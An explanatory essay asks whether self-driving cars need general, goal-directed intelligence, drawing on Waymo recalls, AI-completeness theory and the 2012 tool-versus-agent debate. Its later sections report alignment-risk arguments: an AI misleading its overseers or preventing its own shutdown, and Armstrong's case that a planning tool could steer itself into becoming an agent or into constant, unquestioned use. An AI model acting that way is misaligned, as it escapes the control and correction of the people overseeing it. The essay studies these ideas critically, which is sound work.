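# Does reliable performance of a narrow task in an open environment require general, goal-directed intelligence?

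## The question and the argument behind it

Engineers, AI researchers and philosophers disagree about how much intelligence a machine needs to do one limited job reliably in a setting where almost anything can happen. Driving is the usual example. Suppose a driverless car approaches a junction on a green light, and a police officer standing in the road holds up a hand to stop it. Under section 21462 of the California Vehicle Code, drivers must obey a traffic signal unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise, so the car should stop. To do so, its software has to distinguish the officer from other people near the road, interpret the gesture, work out that it applies to this car, and give it priority over the light.

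Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has worked for years on getting its cars to follow hand signals, and Salon's *Waymo driverless cars now understand hand signals from police officers* (2019) was an early report of success. In November 2026 the company recalled its fleet because of how its cars respond when people direct traffic by hand. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software by the time of the recall. The recall came seven years after the early report of success, and most of the dispute is about what it takes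 to make such an ability reliable.

Waymo's crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, contain similar cases. NHTSA's *Report 30270-14977* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin in May 2026 that stopped at a junction where officers were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear and moved off. An officer had directed another car into the junction, and the two collided, with no reported injuries. Waiting for a gap is sound practice at an ordinary junction, but here the officers decided who went next. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13664* (2026) records that a Waymo car with a green light in Los Angeles that January did begin to slow for an officer in the roadway, but it and an SUV then collided. Such reports do not establish fault.

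Police officers in four US cities described the same weakness to the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a police research organisation. In PERF's *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025), a San Francisco deputy chief recalls that when motorcycle officers were holding traffic for a motorcade, a Waymo car stopped, then drove around an officer and into the motorcade's lane. PERF remarks that even a novice driver can easily interpret a traffic officer's instructions. Yet the officers had not found that driverless cars endanger the public more than human drivers do, and Waymo reports 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. A system can therefore do very well on average and still fail at something that people find easy.

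One of two broad ways to make the car better at this is to give it wider knowledge. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes using a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, to interpret an officer's signals in the context of the scene. Waymo trained the model with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI. The model gives the driving system "hints" but does not steer, because it is too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning.

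The other way is to build a specialised recogniser. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026) describes one for Chinese police gestures that works from continuous video and can defer a decision when its confidence is low. This approach turns an officer's behaviour into a fixed list of commands, which can be short. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) identifies only one public dataset of police gestures: 21 videos, some shot indoors, of people imitating eight standard gestures.

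General models have had trouble with gestures as well. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025) found that such models missed what people's gestures meant for traffic, and *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) found that their readings of gestures were not yet reliable enough for safety-critical decisions. Both papers tested models without special training on gestures, so the results are weak evidence about a model that a company has adapted to driving. General models have also improved quickly since then.

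### Terms

A *narrow task* has a limited kind of output and a limited measure of success. Driving from one address to another is a narrow task because the outputs are steering, braking, acceleration and signals, and success means arriving safely and lawfully in a reasonable time. An *open environment* is a setting, such as a city street, whose possible situations nobody can list in advance, so some will be new to the system. Chess is complicated but closed, because the rules fix every legal position. *Distributional shift* is a change between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which people use it, and some shift is normal in an open environment.

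*Reliability* here means the number of failures per unit of exposure, such as crashes per million miles. That number depends on what counts as a failure. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), for example, defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which a driverless car cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 of these in the affected area during the peak of one power outage. In over 96 percent of cases the car then continued by itself, and staff retrieved the others. Most of those stops would not appear in a crash count. A reliable system can still fail sometimes, so anyone who argues that reliability requires a certain kind of mind should state what failure rate they mean.

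People easily confuse having a world model, being generally intelligent and being goal-directed. A *world model* is information inside a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. A self-driving car has at least a partial world model if it predicts that a cyclist will swerve around a parked van, or that the driver behind will brake when the car brakes. A *causal model* also predicts what happens when someone changes part of the world from outside. A system can predict from records of ordinary traffic that cars will stop at a red light, but it needs something closer to a causal model to predict that they will go when an officer overrides the light.

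*General intelligence* is competence across many different tasks, including ones the system wasn't built or trained for. A *goal-directed* or *agentic* system chooses actions because of their predicted effect on an outcome. A system is more goal-directed when it considers a longer time span or a wider range of means. A planner that compares the next few seconds of possible steering and braking is slightly goal-directed. A system that petitioned the city to remove a junction so that its trips would be shorter would be much more goal-directed.

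Each of these properties can occur without much of the others. Weather-forecasting software contains a detailed model of the atmosphere, but it pursues no outcome and can do nothing else. A chess program chooses moves for their effect on the result but represents nothing outside the game. A system that answers questions about medicine, law and cooking, but leaves every action to the user, has fairly general competence and little goal-directedness. Much of the dispute is about whether the properties can still occur separately as systems become more capable.

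### The long tail

The *long tail* is the many kinds of event that are each very rare but together common. Suppose there are 1,000 such kinds, and a car meets each of them once in 10 million miles on average. It would then meet one of these events every 10,000 miles, and a fleet driving two million miles a week would meet about 200 a week. Even if the cars responded correctly to 99% of them, the tail alone would still cause a failure every million miles.

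How far experience can solve the problem depends on how rare events are distributed among kinds. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability that a fleet has not encountered a given kind of event after *m* miles is e^(−*m*/10,000,000). After 10 million miles that is about 37 percent, so about 370 of the 1,000 kinds are still unseen, and the fleet encounters one of these about every 27,000 miles. After 200 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo reports, the fleet has almost certainly encountered all of them.

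Suppose instead that there are a million kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. The combined rate is still one event every 10,000 miles, but after 200 million miles the fleet has encountered only about 2 percent of the kinds, and nearly every rare event is still the first of its kind. In the first case, a company can collect examples and train on them, while in the second it needs a system that responds well to things absent from its training. We can't tell from the combined rate which case real roads resemble. The number of kinds also depends on how well the system generalises, since a fallen mattress and a fallen sofa may count as one kind or two. Waymo concedes that it is impossible to find every edge case on the road, and uses simulation to produce some of the rarest before its cars encounter them.

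In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Hogan gives examples that would be hard to list beforehand. The person waving the car through a red light may not be a police officer, or a real officer may divert the car toward a highway where it isn't permitted to drive. Hogan expects engineers to solve such cases as they come up, much as human drivers learn to handle them. He is assuming that the tail is more like the first world than the second.

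### Driving levels and the operating domain

Engineers can also respond to the tail by making the environment less open. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary and sorts driving features by how much of the driving task they perform. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs all of it.

| Level | Name | Division of work |
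|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system helps with either steering or speed; a person does the rest |
| 2 | Partial automation | The system controls steering and speed; a person supervises throughout |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The system drives under set conditions; a person takes over on request |
| 4 | High automation | The system drives under set conditions and needs no person as a fallback |
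| 5 | Full automation | The system drives wherever and whenever a competent person could |

The set conditions are the system's *operating domain*, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which it may work. Engineering documents call this the "operational design domain". Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. Waymo's robotaxis work at Level 4. The difference between Levels 2 and 4 matters when comparing driving records, because Level 2 miles include the supervising driver's corrections and so don't measure how reliable the system would be alone.

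A company can also shrink the domain after a failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied Waymo car that encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on April 20, 2026. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and refreshed its maps while its engineers worked on a permanent fix. Police in Austin also work with the companies to exclude cars from special events and other sensitive places, and generally recommend that the cars stay 1,000 feet away.

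An operating domain limits the situations a car can meet, but the range remains open-ended. The domain can exclude snow or freeways, but it cannot exclude a police officer from an ordinary street, and the report on the Austin collision lists the car as inside its domain. The software must also detect when the car is about to leave the domain. EVKX's *Operational Design Domain* points out that this requires live evidence about weather, sensors and the road as well as a position on a map.

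At the boundary, a Level 4 car reaches what the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* calls a *minimal risk condition*, which usually means stopping somewhere reasonably safe. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites driverless cars that blocked emergency scenes, where the stationary car was the hazard. Stopping sensibly therefore also requires some understanding of the scene, though probably less than driving through it would.

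### The five-step argument

*Alignment risk* is the risk that an AI system competently pursues something other than what its developers and users want. Developers specify goals imperfectly, and training can produce aims that match the intended ones during training but diverge later. A capable goal-directed system could then take harmful actions, such as misleading its overseers or preventing its own shutdown, because these help achieve many different aims. Greater competence can make this problem worse, although it usually makes ordinary malfunctions less likely.

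If reliable driving needed such a system, the self-driving cars that people take to work would carry alignment risk. The argument for that conclusion has five steps, reconstructed here from claims that usually appear separately. Many people who accept the early steps reject the later ones.

1. Reliability in an open environment requires handling new situations. The contrary view is that a restricted operating domain, a safe stop and a human helper on call can make new situations rare enough, or harmless enough, to leave unsolved.
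2. Handling new situations requires a world model wider than the task. Opponents answer that large amounts of driving data and broad categories such as "unknown obstacle" are enough, with no knowledge of life beyond the road.
3. A wide enough world model amounts to general intelligence. Against this, a model may cover everything that happens on streets and still be useless for drafting a contract or running a laboratory.
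4. Using such a model well requires pursuing goals. On the opposing view, a system can use its model to predict, answer or rank options while people choose the ends.
5. Pursuing goals raises alignment risk. Critics reply that a goal which covers a few seconds of steering, and lapses when the passenger gets out, leaves almost no room for dangerous means.

The conclusion follows only if all five steps hold. Someone who gives each step a probability of 80 percent, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 33 percent. Some steps also have more evidence than others. Driving provides direct evidence about the first two, and the proofs published between 2024 and 2026 that certain capable agents must contain world models are relevant to the second. The step from a wide model to general intelligence is the vaguest, because there is no agreed threshold for "wide enough".

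Waymo's use of Gemini does not establish that interpreting an officer's signals requires general knowledge, because a large enough specialised system might also manage it. But a company may choose a general model simply because it is cheaper or better than the specialised alternatives. Ordinary products would then have general capability without strictly needing it, and the fourth and fifth steps would matter even to someone who rejects the second and third.

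An exchange on the forum LessWrong covers much of the disagreement. In *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, the pseudonymous author kraemahz (2022) accepted that systems like Waymo's could operate in constrained urban areas, but asked whether a Level 5 car would need artificial general intelligence (AGI) to match people everywhere else. For kraemahz, the difficulty is predicting other agents, some of them hostile, such as people who box the car in, throw paint at its sensors or pose as road workers to rob it.

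One reply was that human drivers do not handle such attacks especially well either, and that cars should be designed around the rules people actually follow, which differ from the written ones. Another commenter said that a car only has to make the kind of decision a person makes in a few seconds, which leaves out much of what a general intelligence could do. On both views, a car needs to handle only what a human driver can, rather than everything. Neither reply establishes how much of their general intelligence a person uses in those few seconds, for example to judge whether the man in the road in a high-visibility jacket is a road worker.

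## AI-complete problems: the idea and its use for driving, 1960 to today

In asking whether full self-driving is "AGI-complete", kraemahz used a term from a much older discussion about language. A problem is *AI-complete* if solving it would provide the means to solve every problem that human intelligence can solve. If driving were AI-complete, nobody could build a fully competent driving system without also producing a general intelligence, and the second and third steps of the five-step argument would need no further evidence.

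### The box in the pen

The argument began with machine translation. The logician Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, asked how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a children's story where Little John has been looking for his toy box and has just found it. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have a different word for each. English readers choose the enclosure at once because they know that a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could make the same choice.

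Other researchers hoped to solve such cases with more context. In a 1949 memorandum that helped to start research on machine translation, Warren Weaver had suggested looking at some number of words on either side of the ambiguous one. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know about the world, since the story never mentions the size of anything. A program that relies on neighbouring words may translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly, but will then mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen", because the neighbouring words are the same.

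Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this would take "a universal encyclopedia" on top of the dictionary, and he dismissed the idea as "utterly chimerical". Storing facts would not be enough, because the machine would also have to infer new ones as needed. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs, for example, also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end, and works these facts out when they matter.

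Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole article might contain none. But as long as they occur sometimes, he argued, a person has to check the output for it to match a qualified translator's work. He also warned of what earlier writers had called the "80% fallacy". He wrote that the last 20 percent of the work takes many times the effort of the first 80, and that a few percent stay out of reach. This is the same long-tail problem that occurs in driving. Two years later Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that fully automatic translation "will never approach" the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

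### Where the term comes from

Reference works credit the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining the term "AI-complete", and the evidence for this is fairly good. Mallery (1988) states in a footnote to *Thinking About Foreign Policy* that Montalvo coined it, by analogy with NP-completeness, for problems as hard as "making computers as intelligent as people". Mallery worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory and thanks Montalvo, among others, for conversations that informed the work, so he was in a position to know. He doesn't say when she coined the term, but it was in use before his paper. The computer scientist Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, cites a March 1987 dissertation by Erik Mueller among the works that use it.

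Mallery applied the term to understanding ordinary written language. Commercial AI at the time was mostly expert systems, which apply hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules to one subject. According to Mallery, these systems worked best where the subject had clear boundaries, changed little and could be described completely. Outside those boundaries they failed suddenly, and they could not detect that they had crossed them. Although language has no such boundaries, Mallery expected steadily better partial systems long before a full solution.

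For years the term remained informal. In 1991 the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, described AI-complete problems as "just too hard". Its examples were seeing and understanding language as well as a human does. It said that both problems may look modular, but that every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context they seemed to require.

### How a reduction works

The analogy with NP-completeness offers a more exact meaning than "too hard". NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a quick procedure that rewrites any instance of A as an instance of B whose answer also answers the original instance.

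A program that can tell whether a party of 100 guests includes ten who all know one another can also tell whether it includes ten who are all strangers. You give the program a new guest list that marks every pair of strangers as acquainted and every acquainted pair as strangers. Any ten people who all know one another on the new list are all strangers at the actual party. The acquaintance problem is therefore at least as hard as the stranger problem.

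A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

To apply this idea to AI, theorists replace NP with the class of problems that people can solve. They represent people by an *oracle*, a component that returns answers without the theory having to explain how. Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, proposed a model of computation that includes a human. Yampolskiy describes several versions of the model, in which the person may answer in a fixed time, take longer over longer questions, be right only with a certain probability, or do better for a reward. Shahaf and Amir then classify problems by how much of the work the human and the machine each do. They also reduce understanding written language to understanding speech, since ordinary software can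 read a text aloud. Amir's motive, according to a University of Illinois account of his project, was that AI researchers had been splitting such problems into elements and solving those in isolation, which he thought missed the core that the problems share.

Yampolskiy imagines an oracle that combines all human minds and can do whatever any person can do. He calls a problem AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and if every other problem the oracle can solve can be converted into it in polynomial time. His first example is the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is human. People can pass the test, so the oracle can too, which meets the first condition. The test meets the second condition because the judge can pose any problem the oracle can solve, such as diagnosing an illness from symptoms, as a question and read the solution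 from the partner's reply. Copying the problem's input into a question takes very little time.

The proof's weak point is that the oracle combines all human minds, while a machine in a Turing test only has to pass for one person. If a judge asked for a proof of a difficult theorem, most people would say that they couldn't give one, and a machine that gave the same reply would pass without solving anything. The reduction works if the judge insists on the best answer that any human could give. The proof then supports the claim that unrestricted question answering at that level is AI-complete, which is close to true by definition.

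Its value lies more in the test that Yampolskiy derives for other problems. A problem passes if every question that a judge might ask can be written as an instance of it, and a solution would then contain the answer. Chess fails this test. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so an arrangement of pieces carries at most about 237 bits, or roughly 30 characters of text. Most questions are too long to fit, and a chess move can express few answers.

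### The same reduction for driving

A car's cameras take in far more than the 237 bits of input in chess, and a roadside board can display any question. The car outputs only a path, but it can answer yes or no by choosing a branch at a fork in the road.

In the replies to kraemahz, a commenter called Viliam described such a construction as a joke. For any ethical question of the form "is it better to do X or Y?", a barrier with two gates appears in front of a speeding car. One gate is marked to show that X will happen to whoever drives through it, and the other is marked the same way for Y. The same setup works for other questions. If the barrier reads "Is 7,919 a prime number?" and the gates are marked "yes" and "no", the car answers by choosing a gate. Five pairs of gates are enough to select a letter, so with enough gates the car could write an essay.

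The construction fails as a reduction because driving well does not require the right answer. In a valid reduction, every correct solution to the new problem must yield the correct answer to the old one. Correct driving means arriving safely and lawfully. If the road is clear behind both gates, a car that takes the wrong gate has driven just as well as one that takes the right gate. If there is a wall behind the wrong gate, a car that stops at the barrier has still done nothing unsafe. Requiring the car to follow any instruction on a sign would repair the construction, but the task would then be question answering, with the car's route serving only to record the answer.

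The problems a car meets on real roads aren't arbitrary either. The law determines which signs a driver must obey, and nobody designs streets to test whoever drives on them. An officer at a junction can do something the car hasn't encountered before, but almost always for one of a few purposes, such as getting it to stop, wait, go or turn.

This does not prove that driving isn't AI-complete, since someone might find a cleverer encoding. Yampolskiy's list of likely AI-complete problems includes dreaming and foreign policy but not driving.

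More importantly, driving could fail Yampolskiy's test and still require very wide knowledge. The test shows how much people can ask through a problem and how much they can read off its solution, but not what a system must contain to solve it. A system with a full human understanding of the world whose only output was a steering wheel and pedals would be generally intelligent, but nobody could get a medical diagnosis out of it.

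The opposite reduction, from driving to question answering, is easy. If a machine could answer questions as well as a person, and fast enough, a car could be driven by giving the machine a description of the scene, asking what the car should do, and following the answer. This shows that general intelligence is sufficient for driving, but does not show whether it is necessary.

In a 2019 blog post, *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Brooks argued that a machine with human-level general intelligence ought to be able to drive, so such a machine cannot arrive before self-driving cars do. He also said that a self-driving car does not need human-level intelligence. When a reader objected that full autonomy would take almost complete AGI, Brooks answered that he was "not so sure" about Level 5. He expected people to change the roads to suit the cars.

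Brooks based his dates on a remark by Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, that driverless cars would be slowly integrated onto the roads over 30 to 50 years. Another reader pointed out that Urmson also expected small deployments within five years, and Brooks replied that those would not be Level 5. But the 30 to 50 years may be the time it takes to build and replace vehicles, in which case the remark doesn't indicate when the technology or AGI will arrive.

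Progress since then has also been less orderly than the argument assumes. General models now answer questions across most subjects, yet Waymo still does not use the model it trained with Gemini to steer its cars. Brooks can reply that a machine that cannot drive does not yet have human-level general intelligence. The argument then still holds, but a system could be very general in other respects, and raise the corresponding risks, before it can drive.

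### Worst case and average case

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, because a method counts as a solution only if it handles every instance, so most instances of an NP-complete problem can still be easy. Delivery companies plan routes every day with programs for NP-complete problems, since the instances they meet are seldom the hardest and a nearly optimal route is good enough. Yampolskiy's definitions also concern the worst case, whereas safety statistics are averages that weight each situation by how often it occurs.

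A car can therefore be unable to handle the hardest part of driving and still have an excellent record. Suppose that human drivers have a serious crash every 5 million miles, and that a driverless car has one every 20 million miles in ordinary traffic but also crashes in every situation that demands general intelligence. If it meets such a situation once in 10 million miles, it has a serious crash about every 6.7 million miles and is safer than the human drivers. If it meets one every million miles, it crashes more than five times as often as they do. These figures are invented, but they show that people who agree about what a car cannot do may still disagree about whether it is safe enough.

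The literature on AI-completeness includes an average-case definition, which Luis von Ahn and colleagues gave in 2003 in their work on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In Yampolskiy's account, they define an AI problem by a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and the right answer to each. A program solves the problem with a given probability if it answers a randomly drawn instance correctly, within a time limit, at least that often. The problem counts as hard if no current program can do this and AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find. Yampolskiy remarks that this makes hardness a matter of consensus.

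For driving, this is the more useful definition. Under it, a sunny suburb and a mountain pass in snow are different problems, even for the same car and measure of success, because the distributions differ. When a company sets an operating domain, it is choosing a distribution. Brooks made a related point to a reader who offered him a ride in a Tesla on the Massachusetts Turnpike. He said that "average case performance does not include edge case performance", and that the edge cases were delaying deployment.

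The worst case also matters when someone deliberately chooses the situations a system faces. Amateurs have beaten Go programs much stronger than any human player by steering games into positions that the programs misjudge. In the discussion that kraemahz started, Viliam expected criminals to exploit self-driving cars in a similar way. A group could block a road, or set up cardboard figures that the software takes for people. A human driver might recognise the ambush and keep going, but a car that always stops would make it profitable. Another commenter, ChristianKl, had heard of an unwritten rule in Karachi that drivers waiting at a red light on an empty road should drive off if a motorcycle pulls up beside them, in case the rider means to rob them.

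Kraemahz ended by asking whether better-than-human driving in normal traffic could make up for worse-than-human driving in extreme situations. By the arithmetic above, it can if those situations stay rare and the failures are mild. Attackers could make such situations more common, and a driving record from a period without attacks would contain no sign of that risk.

### The case for calling driving AI-complete

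Much of driving consists of predicting what people will do, and they act for reasons that come from every part of life. This is the best argument that driving needs general intelligence, although it is not a formal reduction. A man may step off the kerb because his daughter has dropped a toy, a driver may brake in an empty street to look for a house number, and a line of cars may run a red light because it is a funeral procession. Signs can require similar judgement. A car should stop for a hand-painted roadside board that reads "BRIDGE OUT" but not for one that reads "YARD SALE", so it has to read the board, decide whether to believe it, and consider who would have put it there and why. Nobody can say in advance which facts about human life such judgements will require, so the designers seem to need Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopedia.

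ChristianKl replied that a car needs only the decisions that people make in a few seconds. This counts against the fourth and fifth steps of the five-step argument, since it excludes plans that run over days. It is much weaker against the second step, because a quick decision can still require knowledge of the world. Readers of the story about Little John work out the meaning of "pen" in well under a second, and Bar-Hillel chose the sentence containing it because working out the meaning takes such knowledge.

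A better reply is that a driver can respond to many different situations in the same way, whereas a translator needs a different word for each meaning. People step into the road for many reasons, and nearly all of them call for braking. A car can slow down for both a worried father and a drunk without telling them apart. It needs only the information that would change its path. Officers, improvised signs and ambushes are difficult because the right path then depends on what people mean. Nobody has measured how much knowledge driving still requires after removing the distinctions that don't affect the path, and the second step depends largely on that amount.

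Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, once said that there were "no fundamental challenges remaining" for Level 5, only many small problems and the work of putting the system together, according to Gizmodo. He later wrote, on 3 July 2021, that generalised self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI" and that he had not expected it to be so hard, NDTV reported. His reason, according to Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*, was that the road system is designed for "biological neural nets with optical imagers", meaning brains with eyes.

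Elon Musk returned to the difficulty in January 2026, when the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) released Alpamayo, a family of open models and tools meant to help cars reason through rare situations with "humanlike judgment". He responded that it is easy to get to 99 percent and then "super hard to solve the long tail of the distribution" (Asianet Newsable, *Elon Musk Shrugs Off Nvidia’s Alpamayo Hype, Says Tesla Is Already There*). He also said it takes several years to get from a system that "sort of works" to one that is much safer than a human (Tesla North, *Elon Musk*, 2026). He was talking about a competitor and had an interest in making the remaining work sound long.

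These statements do not amount to a claim that driving is AI-complete. Seeing, predicting movement and acting in physical space may well be a large part of real-world AI, but a system could do all of them without being competent at much else. Musk's point about brains and eyes is a reason to use cameras and neural networks, and has little bearing on whether a car needs general reasoning. His change of mind is better evidence about the long tail, because his company had expected only small problems and then ran into harder ones.

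### Tasks that people once called AI-complete

Researchers have since made great progress on several problems once called AI-complete, which gives some indication of what the label predicts. LessWrong's *AI-complete* notes that people often put machine translation in this class, and translation passes Yampolskiy's test better than driving does. Suppose a translator has to put this text into French: "The ring is in the box if 7,919 is prime, and in the drawer if it is not. The one with the ring in it is green." In French a box is feminine and a drawer is masculine, so the translator has to know whether 7,919 is prime to choose between *celle* and *celui* at the start of the second sentence. Rewording the sentence could avoid the choice, but a faithful translation depends on arithmetic. Other texts could make it depend on medicine or law, so in the worst case translation can require almost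 anything.

Specialised systems nevertheless became good at translation first. In 2016 Google began to move its translation service to neural networks that had learned from pairs of matching sentences. These networks could only translate, and millions of people relied on them for everyday text. This supports the average-case view that a narrow system can do most of a task well even if part of it is AI-complete, since hardly anyone writes sentences like the one about the ring. It also counts against taking "AI-complete" to mean that useful systems are far away. It does not refute Bar-Hillel, who had allowed that his difficult sentences might be rare.

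General language models then overtook the specialised systems for many language pairs, particularly where the right wording depends on a long context or on knowledge that the text leaves out. They have little difficulty with Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen. This supports his view that the remaining cases require knowledge of the world, but contradicts his view that no machine could have it. Training on enormous amounts of varied text provided a workable substitute for the encyclopedia he thought nobody could write. The general models were also far larger than the specialised ones and had learned from far more data, so their breadth may not fully explain the improvement.

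Translation did not lead to general intelligence in the way the word "complete" suggests, because nobody built a perfect translator and then used it to solve other problems. The connection was through engineering. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and first demonstrated it on translation. The design turned out to work for many other tasks, although the translation networks built with it were still narrow.

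In vision, by contrast, specialised networks learned to recognise faces, read number plates and find tumours in scans without any wider understanding. A 1992 encyclopedia entry that Yampolskiy quotes had called vision AI-complete only if "interpreting" an image is understood broadly enough. A specialised recogniser may be enough to identify what is in a picture, but explaining why the people in it look embarrassed requires much more. This suggests that whether a task is called AI-complete often depends on how broadly people describe it. The same is true of driving, since Level 4 driving in one city is a very different task from Level 5 driving everywhere.

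Programming is the clearest success for general systems. Yampolskiy classed it as AI-hard, or at least as hard as an AI-complete problem, because one could ask for a program that passes the Turing test. When he wrote, no software could turn ordinary descriptions into working programs outside narrow domains. General language models, rather than specialised program generators, made this possible and now do it routinely.

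In these few cases, general models did best where both the request and the result can be almost anything, as in programming and difficult translation. Specialised systems were enough where the result is one of a limited set, as in chess or face recognition. Driving has open-ended input but limited output, so these cases do not show which kind of system it needs. Mistakes are also harder to catch in time in driving than in translation. Bar-Hillel proposed that a human editor correct the machine's sentences before anyone relied on them. A car in traffic has to act before anyone can check its decision, and remote staff can usually help only once the car has slowed down or stopped.

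## Whether tools turn into agents: the debate from 2012

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that an advanced AI system could be a *tool* that works out what to do, shows its reasoning and leaves the action to people. People would then have a role like that of Bar-Hillel's human editor. Karnofsky was criticizing the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff expected advanced AI to pursue goals. The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument. If Karnofsky was right, the fourth step of the five-step argument fails, because a system could use a wide world model well without pursuing goals.

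His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The software has no reason to trick anyone into accepting its first suggestion.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool reports it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. He believed that programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software, and so could choose which kind of program to build. IBM's Watson gave answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have listed its candidate answers with their scores.

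Karnofsky also considered the objection that a tool might need more data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself an action. He answered that the tool could recommend collecting more, and that people could automate particular kinds of collection once they had seen them work safely. Another objection was that programmers might build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He thought the remedy was security against reckless programmers, since people in such a hurry would ignore any theory of safe goals.

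A traveller has minutes to consider a route, but a car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second. A tool in Karnofsky's sense can therefore plan a trip but not drive the car. His proposal is still relevant to driving because it raises the question of how much goal-directedness comes with a system that acts.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) that a powerful tool would be almost as hard to make safe as an agent. He pointed out that a planner has to use shortcuts because it cannot examine every possible plan, so the plan it returns depends on how it searches as well as on its goal. Even a designer who stated the goal perfectly would not know what sort of plan to expect.

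Reporting the plan is also hard. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a cancer drug, people may be unable to confirm that the resulting protein will work. The designers could require explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs, but the tool would then be choosing its words for their effect on a person, which is a form of goal-directed action. Yudkowsky repeated a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the tool replies that death is certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast true and means that no money is spent on treatment.

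In the comments, Karnofsky replied that a fixed display routine could present the plan without optimising anything. Programmers could then inspect the output, adjust the program and try again, as they do with ordinary software. Users cannot follow the internal calculations of Google Maps, but they can easily judge the route it displays. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was too generous. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and he expected it to be much harder to work out how it arrived at a recommendation.

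Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without a user's approval. These examples are good evidence against Karnofsky's view of what is normal, but they also weaken the fourth step. Stability control brakes individual wheels only to keep the car on course for the next moment. In this debate, "agent" can mean a system that acts without approval or one that plans broadly towards an outcome, and a system can act without approval while doing very little broad planning.

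### Armstrong's argument and Karnofsky's change of mind

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong argued that a tool might recommend its own conversion into an agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else its owner has. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. The plan need not say so openly. The conversion could be a side effect, or the plan could ensure that people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

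One commenter objected that a tool told to do something limited and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that the instruction "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. He conceded that he had shown this only for a toy case, and that working out how far it extends to real systems would be a much longer project.

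Armstrong's argument works only if the tool can consider plans that involve changing or redeploying itself. A route planner searches only over routes, none of which would turn it into an agent. The argument therefore supports the fourth step only for systems that already have the breadth described in the third, and even then a person has to accept the plan.

Another commenter asked whether a "general intelligence module" would make Google's driverless car dangerous, and if so, why the car would suddenly care about taking over the world. The replies established only that the car was already an agent by one commenter's definition. By Armstrong's argument, the answer would depend on whether the module searched for ways to serve the car's goal or only answered questions about the scene. Waymo's Gemini-trained model is closer to the second kind, because it supplies hints but does not steer.

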